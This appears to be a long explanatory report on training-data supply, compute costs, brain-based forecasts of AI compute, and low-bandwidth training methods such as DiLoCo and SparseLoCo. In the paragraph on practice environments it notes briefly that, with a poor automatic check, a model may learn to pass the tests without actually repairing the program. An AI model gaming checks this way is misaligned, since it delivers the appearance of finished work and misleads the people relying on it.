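*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's main results hold under three ways of counting parameters. But according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula forecasts a larger model's error less accurately as the gap in computing between that model and those used to fit the formula grows.

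Developers now often use far more text than the rule recommends. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 is best only for getting the lowest error from a fixed training budget. The ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model costs less to run for each answer, so with enough users, spending more on its training saves money overall.

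Returns from text diminish quickly. With the C4 constants, halving the extra error caused by limited text takes about seven times as many tokens. This is why developers' demand for text has grown so much faster than the Web.

### Is the text running out?

The best-known estimate of the supply is from the research group Epoch AI, in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024). The researchers started from the size of Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They put Common Crawl's share at 130 trillion, well below the 240 trillion that Li and colleagues extracted, so all of these numbers are rough.

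Villalobos and colleagues assumed that between 10% and 40% of this text was good enough to use after removing duplicates, and that training on it more than once could increase its effective size by up to five times. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens.

Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that trend continued, according to one forecast, a single training run would use the entire stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. This could happen a year earlier if developers trained small models on extra text.

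It is too early to say whether the median was right. Extending the trend from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 gives 36 trillion in April 2025 and 86 trillion in April 2026. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in April 2025, which matches the trend. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (April 2026) reports 20.7 trillion, but for a mid-sized model, so the figure is weak evidence about the largest training runs. Makers of leading systems generally keep the size of their training sets secret, so outsiders cannot tell how close they are to the limit.

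The best web text is already scarce. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) note in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web dataset, has 3.8 trillion tokens, while a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 20 trillion by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Repeating the text helps, but the gains shrink after about four passes.

They then tested whether developers could stop filtering. They trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, using either the whole sample or one of five filtered versions. Small models did better with filtered text, but with at least 330 million parameters and enough passes over the data, models trained on the unfiltered sample overtook those trained on the filtered versions.

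Large models learned even from pages whose words researchers had shuffled. "France" and "Paris" still appear together in a shuffled sentence, which is some evidence that they are connected.

So the usable stock is larger than the filtered sets suggest, but using the rest takes a lot of computing. By extrapolating from larger samples, Mohri and colleagues predict that the full 240 trillion tokens would beat a filtered version at around 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. That is about 20 times the computing at which Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to run out. Unfiltered text is therefore unlikely to help much soon, especially as the prediction is based on models of at most 7 billion parameters.

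### What the Web did not supply

Web pages mostly contain finished work. A published proof seldom includes the failed attempts, and a program's final code doesn't show how its author found the bugs. A model trained only to predict such pages is given many good answers but few examples of how people corrected wrong ones. This training also gives it no feedback on the results of its own actions.

Reinforcement learning fills part of this gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually direct measure of how much reinforcement learning adds when it released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. For a version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly web text, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. The model's average score on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics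 competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The method compares a model's answers to the same problem. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and 4 are correct. A program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average is 0.25. The method subtracts this average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, 0.43, so each correct attempt counts as +1.73 and each wrong one as −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

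If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. So this kind of training only works on problems the model can already solve occasionally, and that starting ability comes from pre-training. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. An untrained model producing random tokens would practically never succeed.

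This makes it hard to say how much of R1-Zero's gain was new ability. If the original model found the right method in one attempt out of six, part of the improvement was using that method reliably. But reliability matters a lot in long tasks, where one wrong step can spoil the result. The large gain also came in mathematics, where a program can check answers much more easily than it can score a history essay or a business plan.

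Developers extend the same idea with practice environments, which give the model a task, some tools and an automatic check. For example, the task may be to repair a faulty program, and the check a set of tests that the repaired version must pass. Practice can add skills such as the teamwork that Zarov and colleagues' agents learned. If the check is poor, though, a model may learn to satisfy the tests without repairing the program.

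Villalobos and colleagues expected that AI would probably have to learn from experience at some point to go beyond human knowledge. AI has gone beyond human knowledge in parts of mathematics. OpenAI's agents could not have copied their proof on the Navier–Stokes problem from the Web, because nobody had found one before.

Synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for training, is the other main supplement. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes Nemotron-CC, a set of 6.3 trillion tokens derived from Common Crawl, of which 1.9 trillion are rewritten web text. Rewriting gives a model several wordings of the same fact, which is more useful than repeating a good page word for word, but it does not add facts that the page lacked. JoyAI-LLM Flash was also trained on large amounts of synthetic data, alongside code, PDF documents and crawls up to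 October 2025.

There is no shortage of synthetic text. Villalobos and colleagues cited a report that OpenAI's models were already writing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Quality is the problem. When models train on model-written text again and again, the results can become more uniform and less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces this risk, and so does checking, which is why synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games. (Some developers generate their text with a competitor's stronger model, which also passes on some of that model's abilities.)

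### Who can get the data

Public web text is the one major ingredient that outsiders can get almost as easily as large firms. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used machines pooled over the Internet to train a model on about 1.09 trillion tokens from DCLM, a public web dataset. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) did the same for a smaller model, using 500 billion tokens from another public web dataset, FineWeb-Edu. Neither group had to crawl the Web itself. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, which can collect newer pages and pages that Common Crawl misses, but crawling at this scale takes considerable money and expertise.

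Firms have a clearer advantage in private data. Common Crawl cannot collect pages behind a login, which excludes much of social media. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social platforms and messaging services each hold around a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens. Yet all this text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand was growing so quickly. It is also split among competing companies, its quality is probably lower, and training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy.

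Video is a more practical source of private data. Google owns YouTube, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated the total stock of video to be equivalent to 1,350 trillion text tokens. They did not think this was enough to prevent a data shortage, but video could teach a model about movement and physical events that people rarely describe in writing.

Parts of the public Web are closing to crawlers. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers pages for a large share of websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers. Common Crawl publishes a list of legal requests from publishers who want their pages left out. In late 2025, it rejected an accusation in The Atlantic that it had "lied to publishers" about its activities.

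Common Crawl's *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reported 2.61 billion pages from 47 million hosts. The August 2026 crawl had 18% fewer pages. Blocking may be part of the reason, but crawl sizes also vary from month to month, and neither announcement gives a cause.

Large firms can pay for access. Google reportedly agreed in early 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. Large firms can also afford to lose or settle a lawsuit. In June 2025, a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that its library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in September.

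Two days after the Anthropic ruling, another judge in the same district decided a similar case in Meta's favour, largely because the authors who sued had not shown that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. Neither decision binds other courts. The open licence on a dataset such as FineWeb covers the collection but not the copyright in each page, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

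A volunteer project could not pay a settlement of that size, but it could avoid most of the risk by using only public-domain or openly licensed text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* lists the Common Pile, with 8 terabytes of such text, and a multilingual collection of 2 trillion tokens without proprietary material. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 2 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 100 billion parameters, somewhat larger than Covenant-72B.

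## How much computing does a leading AI system need, and what does it cost?

A copy of FineWeb costs almost nothing to download. Training on it is expensive, because the program has to push every token through the model. The total depends mostly on two numbers, the parameters $N$ and the training tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, and 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token.

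A parameter $w$ usually multiplies an incoming number $x$, and the program adds the result to a running total that feeds the next layer of the network. That is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Once the model has made its prediction, the program works backwards through the layers to find the gradient. If $\delta$ is how strongly the error depends on that running total, the program has two things left to do for this parameter:

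- It multiplies $\delta$ by $x$ to find how the error depends on the parameter, and adds the result to the gradient (2 FLOP).
- It multiplies $\delta$ by $w$ to find how the error depends on the incoming number, and adds the result to the signal for the previous layer (2 FLOP).

The formula gives about 3.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for GPT-3 and 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> for Chinchilla. Running a finished model to answer questions takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because it doesn't require the backward pass used in training.

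The formula omits the computation for comparing each token with earlier ones, which matters mostly in very long passages. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case $N$ should count only those. DeepSeek's V3, the model behind R1-Zero, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and counting every parameter would overstate this 18-fold. Reinforcement learning also requires computation to generate the model's attempts, including those from which it learns nothing.

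Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the formula becomes $C = 120N^2$, which gives the model size for a given compute budget. A budget of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would suit a model with about 2 trillion parameters, trained on about 41 trillion tokens. A model with ten times as many parameters would need a hundred times as much computing.

### Estimates for named models

Makers of leading models now seldom publish how much computing they use for training, so outsiders have to estimate it. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, so 25,000 of them could perform at most about 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 95 days. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for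 each other. If they averaged a third of their top speed, the total would be about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

| Model | Training FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Chips and training time |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Published parameters and tokens |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Comparison with other models |
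| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Chips, training time and company statements |

These estimates vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI labels its estimate for xAI's Grok 3 as high-precision, the one for GPT-4 as low-precision and the one for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. For some other models, it estimates compute from test scores, since models trained with more computing generally score higher. When its researchers tested this method on models whose compute they knew, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, they got 4.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

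The largest known training run is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Transformer doubts suggestions that xAI had already reached 10<sup>27</sup>, and mentions other estimates closer to 10<sup>26</sup>. Grok 4 still held the record on Epoch AI's list in September 2026, though probably more because developers kept the compute of newer runs secret than because those runs were smaller. If the compute of the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, as it had since 2020, the largest run in December 2026 would use about 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But Josh You of Epoch AI predicted in autumn 2025 that no new pre-training run would reach even 10<sup>27</sup> before 2027.

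He thought OpenAI had too few chips. It had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them for months. But by the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so 200,000 would have been only 12%. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI used that many for a single run.

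More computing doesn't guarantee a better model. GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning gave similar gains with much less compute. Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its larger training run. A developer needs a great deal of computing to be among the leaders, but its rank among them also depends on its methods.

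### The price of one run

The cost of a run like Grok 4's is fairly easy to work out. A well-run training job gets about 40% of an H100's top speed, or 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second:

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14}} = 1.25 \times 10^{12} \text{ chip-seconds} \approx 347 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

On 100,000 chips this takes 3,472 hours, or about 145 days.

Renters paid an average of $2.74 an hour for an H100 in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. The cloud provider Nebius raised its price for customers without a long contract from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

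| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 347 million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| $2.74 (completed rentals) | $950 million |
| $3.53 (median advertised price) | $1.2 billion |
| $4.50 (Nebius, without a long contract) | $1.6 billion |

These prices rose during 2026, although the chips were getting older. In May, Epoch AI estimated the increase that year at about 30% and thought Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause. By October, the increase was 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The same run would have cost roughly $700 million at January's H100 price.

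A run this large also needs its chips in well-connected blocks, whose prices can move differently from the average. Rental contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November. But according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI and rents out chips, said prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and rising significantly for large blocks with good networking. Sen writes in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX has reportedly offered one block of about 50,000 H200s at around $5 per chip-hour. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so the run would take 290 days on that block and cost $1.7 billion.

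Owners pay much less per hour. The Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Spread over six years, that is 95 cents an hour. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts running costs at $0.9 billion a year for a typical one-gigawatt site, which would add about 16 cents an hour if New Carlisle's costs are the same. At $1.11 an hour, the run costs under $400 million. This estimate ignores interest and assumes the chips are never idle. The owner also needs about $5 billion for 100,000 H100-equivalents before training starts.

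### Why a small owner can't just take longer

A thousand H100s would need 40 years to perform the same number of operations, and SETI@home would have needed about 16,000 years.

Even a company with plenty of patience has reason to stop after about nine months. A developer that wants a model ready by a certain date can start early with the methods and chips of the day, or wait and start with better ones. If the two together improve at a rate $g$, a run of length $T$ gets an amount of useful training proportional to

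$$T \, e^{-gT}$$

This is largest when $T = 1/g$. Epoch AI estimates that each year better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold, and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. That makes $g = \ln(3 \times 1.35) \approx 1.40$ per year, so the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A ten-year run started today will produce a weaker system than a six-month run started nine years from now.

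The estimate is uncertain (6 to 14 months), and developers can add new chips to a run already under way. But the length of runs has been growing about 1.4-fold a year, and on that trend it will reach the limit around 2027. After that, larger runs will need more chips at once. In 8.6 months, 100,000 H100s can perform about 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, less than twice the amount used to train Grok 4.

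### Experiments, failures and customers

The final run is a minority of what a leading developer spends on computing. The best evidence comes from the prospectus that Anthropic published in autumn 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026:

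| Use | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | at most $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude | at most $0.64 billion (estimated) | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion (estimated) | 66% |

At $2.74 an hour, a run like Grok 4's would be 16% of the last row and 11% of the whole bill. Anthropic's own final runs may be larger or smaller, since the breakdown doesn't separate them from experiments, but it does give a rough ceiling. If Anthropic had put all $5.93 billion into a single run at that price, it would have bought about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A fifth of the money would have bought about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, slightly more than Grok 4 used. Anthropic pays different prices and uses several kinds of chips, so these estimates are only accurate to within a factor of a few.

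Developers spend much of their research money on experiments. Before a long training run, they train many smaller models to find out which data, model designs and settings work best, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. A hundred experiments at 1% of the final run's size cost as much as the final run. You told Transformer that the companies were "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments".

The same budget also has to cover failures. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training the largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. After each interruption, training has to resume from the last saved copy, and the work done since then is lost. A completed run can also produce a disappointing model. According to You, OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at programming than a smaller Anthropic model. Meta announced a very large model called Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while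 it was still training, and then delayed its release. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth was 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would cost about $100 million at the October 2026 price.

OpenAI's computing bill is larger than Anthropic's. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. At $2.74 an hour, that would pay for 52 training runs like Grok 4's. One estimate from 2025 is that 44% of OpenAI's computing goes to inference (running trained models), which leaves a little over half for training and experiments.

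Both companies' spending has grown very quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In 2025, computing accounted for $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating costs, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

Customers now cover most of this cost. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and it kept about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. A pooled project that gives its model away would need another source of money for its experiments, even if volunteers donated all the computing for the final training run.

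### Cheaper models and bigger budgets

Leading developers have increased their training compute about fivefold a year, mostly by spending more. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the cost of the hardware for the largest run has roughly tripled each year. If this continued, the hardware for one run would cost about $200 billion in 2030. Epoch AI also gives a low scenario of $30 billion, in which AI progress disappoints investors, and a high one of $1 trillion.

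The cost of using AI at any fixed level of ability falls quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year and less than a cent in two. The rate depends heavily on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME. Epoch AI's estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year across different levels of performance.

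These figures are for running a model. The cost of training one to a fixed level falls more slowly, by about fourfold a year if better methods cut it by a factor of 3 and better chips by a factor of 1.35. For anyone renting H100s in 2026, rental prices rose 35%, so that training cost fell only 2.2-fold.

Falling costs greatly help those behind the leaders. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open-weight models able to run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the leading systems. But most of the good ones came from companies with large clusters of their own, so this is little evidence about who can train such models.

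Being first is harder, because the leaders benefit from the same improvements and also keep increasing their budgets. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run this year and triples that every year, while a small group always has $10 million. If the cost of matching a given model falls fourfold each year, the group can afford to match today's leading model in about 3.3 years. By then the leader is spending $37 billion on a run, and its model gets 3,700 times as much computing as the group's. Even if the leader's budget stayed at $1 billion, the group would be 3.3 years behind.

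The group's best chance is a method that nobody else has. One that cut the computing needed by a factor of 100 would make its $10 million worth as much as the leader's $1 billion. This is possible, but the group would have to find the method without running many large experiments, and keep it secret until it finished, because the leaders could use the same method with a hundred times as much computing.

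### Forecasts from the brain

Long before anyone could estimate what a leading model would cost, forecasters tried to use the human brain to work out how much computing human-level AI would need.

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. He based the estimate on the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. Computer programs could do roughly what the retina does, such as detecting edges and movement, with about a billion instructions per second, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.

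Bostrom counted connections instead, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and about 5 bits per signal to get about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, a thousand times Moravec's figure. Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy compared several methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and that more than 10<sup>21</sup> was unlikely to be needed.

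*Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) cites a range from 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP per second. At the rate chips have been getting cheaper, moving from one end of this range to the other would take 88 years, so one could justify almost any date by choosing a figure within it. Turchin wanted the earliest plausible date for dangerous AI, and so chose a low figure, 10<sup>16</sup>. The supercomputer Summit had already passed that, with 2 × 10<sup>17</sup>.

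He also gives a 2016 estimate that all the computers on the Internet could together perform between 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> and 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP per second. By his threshold, that was enough for at least 20,000 brains, which helps explain why the Internet looked like a likely place for AI to arise. By the end of 2025, however, manufacturers had sold specialised AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, or 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP per second. That is between 13 and 100 times the 2016 estimate for the entire Internet, although the chips reach this speed only with low-precision numbers.

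All of these figures are for running a mind. By Carlsmith's central estimate, a single H100 has enough raw speed to do so. SETI@home also had enough, but it was not a mind. Running current models takes a similar amount of computing. For example, a model that uses 2 trillion parameters per token and writes 50 tokens a second needs about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second.

Training is a separate and much larger expense. Turchin notes that even a correct model of a human mind would need "extensive education". One way to estimate the computing required is to treat a human upbringing as a training run. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, which at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second comes to roughly 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, included this among several estimates in her 2020 report on biological anchors for AI forecasts, but gave it a weight of only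 5%.

DeepSeek-V2, from 2024, took almost exactly that much computing. It could pass exams and write short programs, but it could not do most people's jobs. GPT-4 took about 20 such lifetimes of computing, and Grok 4 took about 500. Even in November 2026, none of the six models Epoch AI tested on its own office work met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

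So 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP was not enough with the methods of 2024. This doesn't show that Carlsmith's estimate for running a brain is wrong, because a child's upbringing differs from a training run. Evolution had already shaped the child's brain, and the thirty-year total doesn't include that earlier computing. (Cotra put the computing done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution at about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP.) Children also learn by acting and seeing what happens, which web text doesn't allow. And people learn from far less language. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words in thirty years, while Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens.

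The brain could also need more than 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At Bostrom's figure of 10<sup>17</sup>, thirty years of computation takes about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which Grok 4 exceeded. At Carlsmith's upper figure of 10<sup>21</sup>, the total is 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, which no model has come close to. All the computing OpenAI planned to buy in 2026 comes to less than 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP at October's H100 rental price.

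Moravec's date for the hardware was about right, since a good home graphics card now exceeds 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. But having tens of thousands of such machines to train a model on turned out to matter much more than matching the brain's speed on one machine.

Cotra put most of the probability on training requirements above 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, assuming the methods of 2020. If methods have since improved threefold a year, a task that needed 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP then needs only about 10<sup>27</sup> now, which is within reach of the largest companies. Her estimate was therefore not necessarily too high, even though models trained with much less than 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP have proved results that mathematicians could not.

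## How can one model be trained on computers joined by slow links?

A small owner who can't wait 40 years for a thousand chips to finish training a model needs more chips. Other people own plenty, but the links between the chips are slow.

Chips in one data-centre server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and links between servers carry tens of gigabytes per second, according to Avraham and colleagues. Long's *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) gives speeds of about 500 gigabits per second inside a data centre and about 200 megabits per second over the Internet. (A byte is eight bits.) Upload speed matters most for home connections, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts a typical home upload at 60 megabits per second, about 8,300 times slower than Long's data-centre figure. Messages take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to cross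 the Internet and return, compared with a few microseconds in a data centre.

Epoch AI worked out what this would mean for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, if the machines exchanged a full gradient after every batch:

- Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 updates.
- A gradient of 671 billion numbers at 32 bits each is about 21 trillion bits. Each machine has to send that much and receive as much again, which takes about 8 days at 60 megabits per second.
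- At 8 days each, 235,000 updates take about 5,000 years.

Adding more machines doesn't help, because each one has to exchange a full gradient no matter how little text it processes. If each exchange is limited to ten minutes, the model can have at most about 600 million parameters.

### Taking many steps between exchanges

The simplest way to reduce traffic over slow links is for the computers to exchange data less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed how to do this with language models in *DiLoCo* (2023). They adapted federated averaging, an older method for training one model on data that stays on many separate devices.

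In DiLoCo, the machines form groups. A group can be one computer or a whole cluster, as long as the links inside it are fast, and each group holds a full copy of the model. Training then repeats one round:

1. Every group starts from the same parameters.
2. Each group trains on its own text for a fixed number of steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result, the pseudo-gradient, records the combined effect of all its local steps.
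4. The groups exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. Every group applies the average to the old shared parameters. This is the outer update, and the next round starts from the result.

Suppose a parameter starts a round at 0.50, and after 500 steps one group has moved it to 0.62 and another to 0.54. The pseudo-gradients are −0.12 and −0.04, which average −0.08. Subtracting that from 0.50 gives 0.58, and both groups continue from there. The copies diverge during a round, but the round is too short for them to become incompatible, as they do when they are averaged only at the end of training.

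The actual outer update also uses momentum, a running memory of earlier rounds:

$$m^{(t)} = \beta\, m^{(t-1)} + \bar{\Delta}^{(t)}, \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \alpha\left(\bar{\Delta}^{(t)} + \beta\, m^{(t)}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the round number, $\theta$ the shared parameters, $\bar{\Delta}$ the average pseudo-gradient, $m$ the memory, $\beta$ the fraction of $m$ that carries over (often 0.9), and $\alpha$ the outer step size. If the groups move a parameter in the same direction round after round, momentum makes the steps larger.

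Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters in eight groups, for 128 rounds of 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average error per token, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computing and 500 times as many exchanges. The model had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training before the groups separated, but starting from random parameters raised perplexity by only about 0.1. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50.

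This saving isn't enough to train a very large model over home connections. In simulations reported in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025), ordinary training of a 671-billion-parameter model needed 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time. DiLoCo with 300 local steps needed 1.7 gigabits per second, which is still 28 times a typical home upload speed.

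### Sending less each time

The groups can also shrink each message. Quantisation rounds each number so that it takes fewer bits. With two bits, for example, a number can have only four possible values. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest changes.

Both lose information. The usual remedy is error feedback, in which each group stores what it did not send and adds it to the next round's changes. Suppose a group has changes of 0.9 and 0.5 for two parameters and can send only one. It sends the 0.9 and keeps the 0.5. If the next round's changes are 0.1 and 0.4, the second parameter's total is 0.9, so the group sends that. Small changes in the same direction add up until they are sent, while random ones mostly cancel out.

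Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined all of this with DiLoCo in a method called SparseLoCo. Each group $r$ carries out the first three lines, and the last produces the new shared model:

$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_r^{(t)}$$

$$\hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)} = Q\left(\text{Top-}k\left(\beta\, e_r^{(t-1)} + \Delta_r^{(t)}\right)\right)$$

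$$e_r^{(t)} = \beta\, e_r^{(t-1)} + \Delta_r^{(t)} - \hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$$

- $\theta^{(t-1)}$ is the shared model at the start of round $t$, and $\theta_r^{(t)}$ is group $r$'s copy after its local steps.
- $\Delta_r^{(t)}$ is the group's pseudo-gradient, and $\hat{\Delta}_r^{(t)}$ is the compressed version that it sends.
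- $e_r^{(t)}$ is the unsent remainder, which starts at zero. $\beta$ is the fraction of it that the group keeps for the next round, normally 0.95.
- $\text{Top-}k$ keeps the $k$ largest values in each block of 4,096, ignoring plus and minus signs, and sets the rest to zero.
- $Q$ rounds the surviving values to two bits.
- $R$ is the number of groups, and $\alpha$ is the outer step size.

The last line has no momentum term. Sarfi and colleagues found that DiLoCo's momentum worked poorly with heavy sparsification, perhaps because it kept repeating the few large changes that were sent. But removing momentum from plain DiLoCo raised the error in their test from 2.76 to 2.87. In SparseLoCo, the unsent remainder largely replaces momentum, since it also accumulates changes from earlier rounds.

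The comparison used a model with 512 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens by eight groups. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo took 15 local steps per round.

| Method | Exchanges | Size of each message | Total per group | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo, sending 3% of values | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

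SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training while sending about 900 times less data in total. Choosing the largest values was essential, because sending a random 3% instead gave an error of 2.98. Rounding the values to two bits barely changed the error, but rounding to one bit raised it sharply, to 4.79.

Sending more values did not always reduce the error, which rose to 2.77 when the groups sent 25% of them, presumably because less remained to act as momentum. The two kinds of saving also conflict. With 50 local steps instead of 15, the best results came from sending 12.5% or 25% of the values, so groups that communicate less often may need larger messages.

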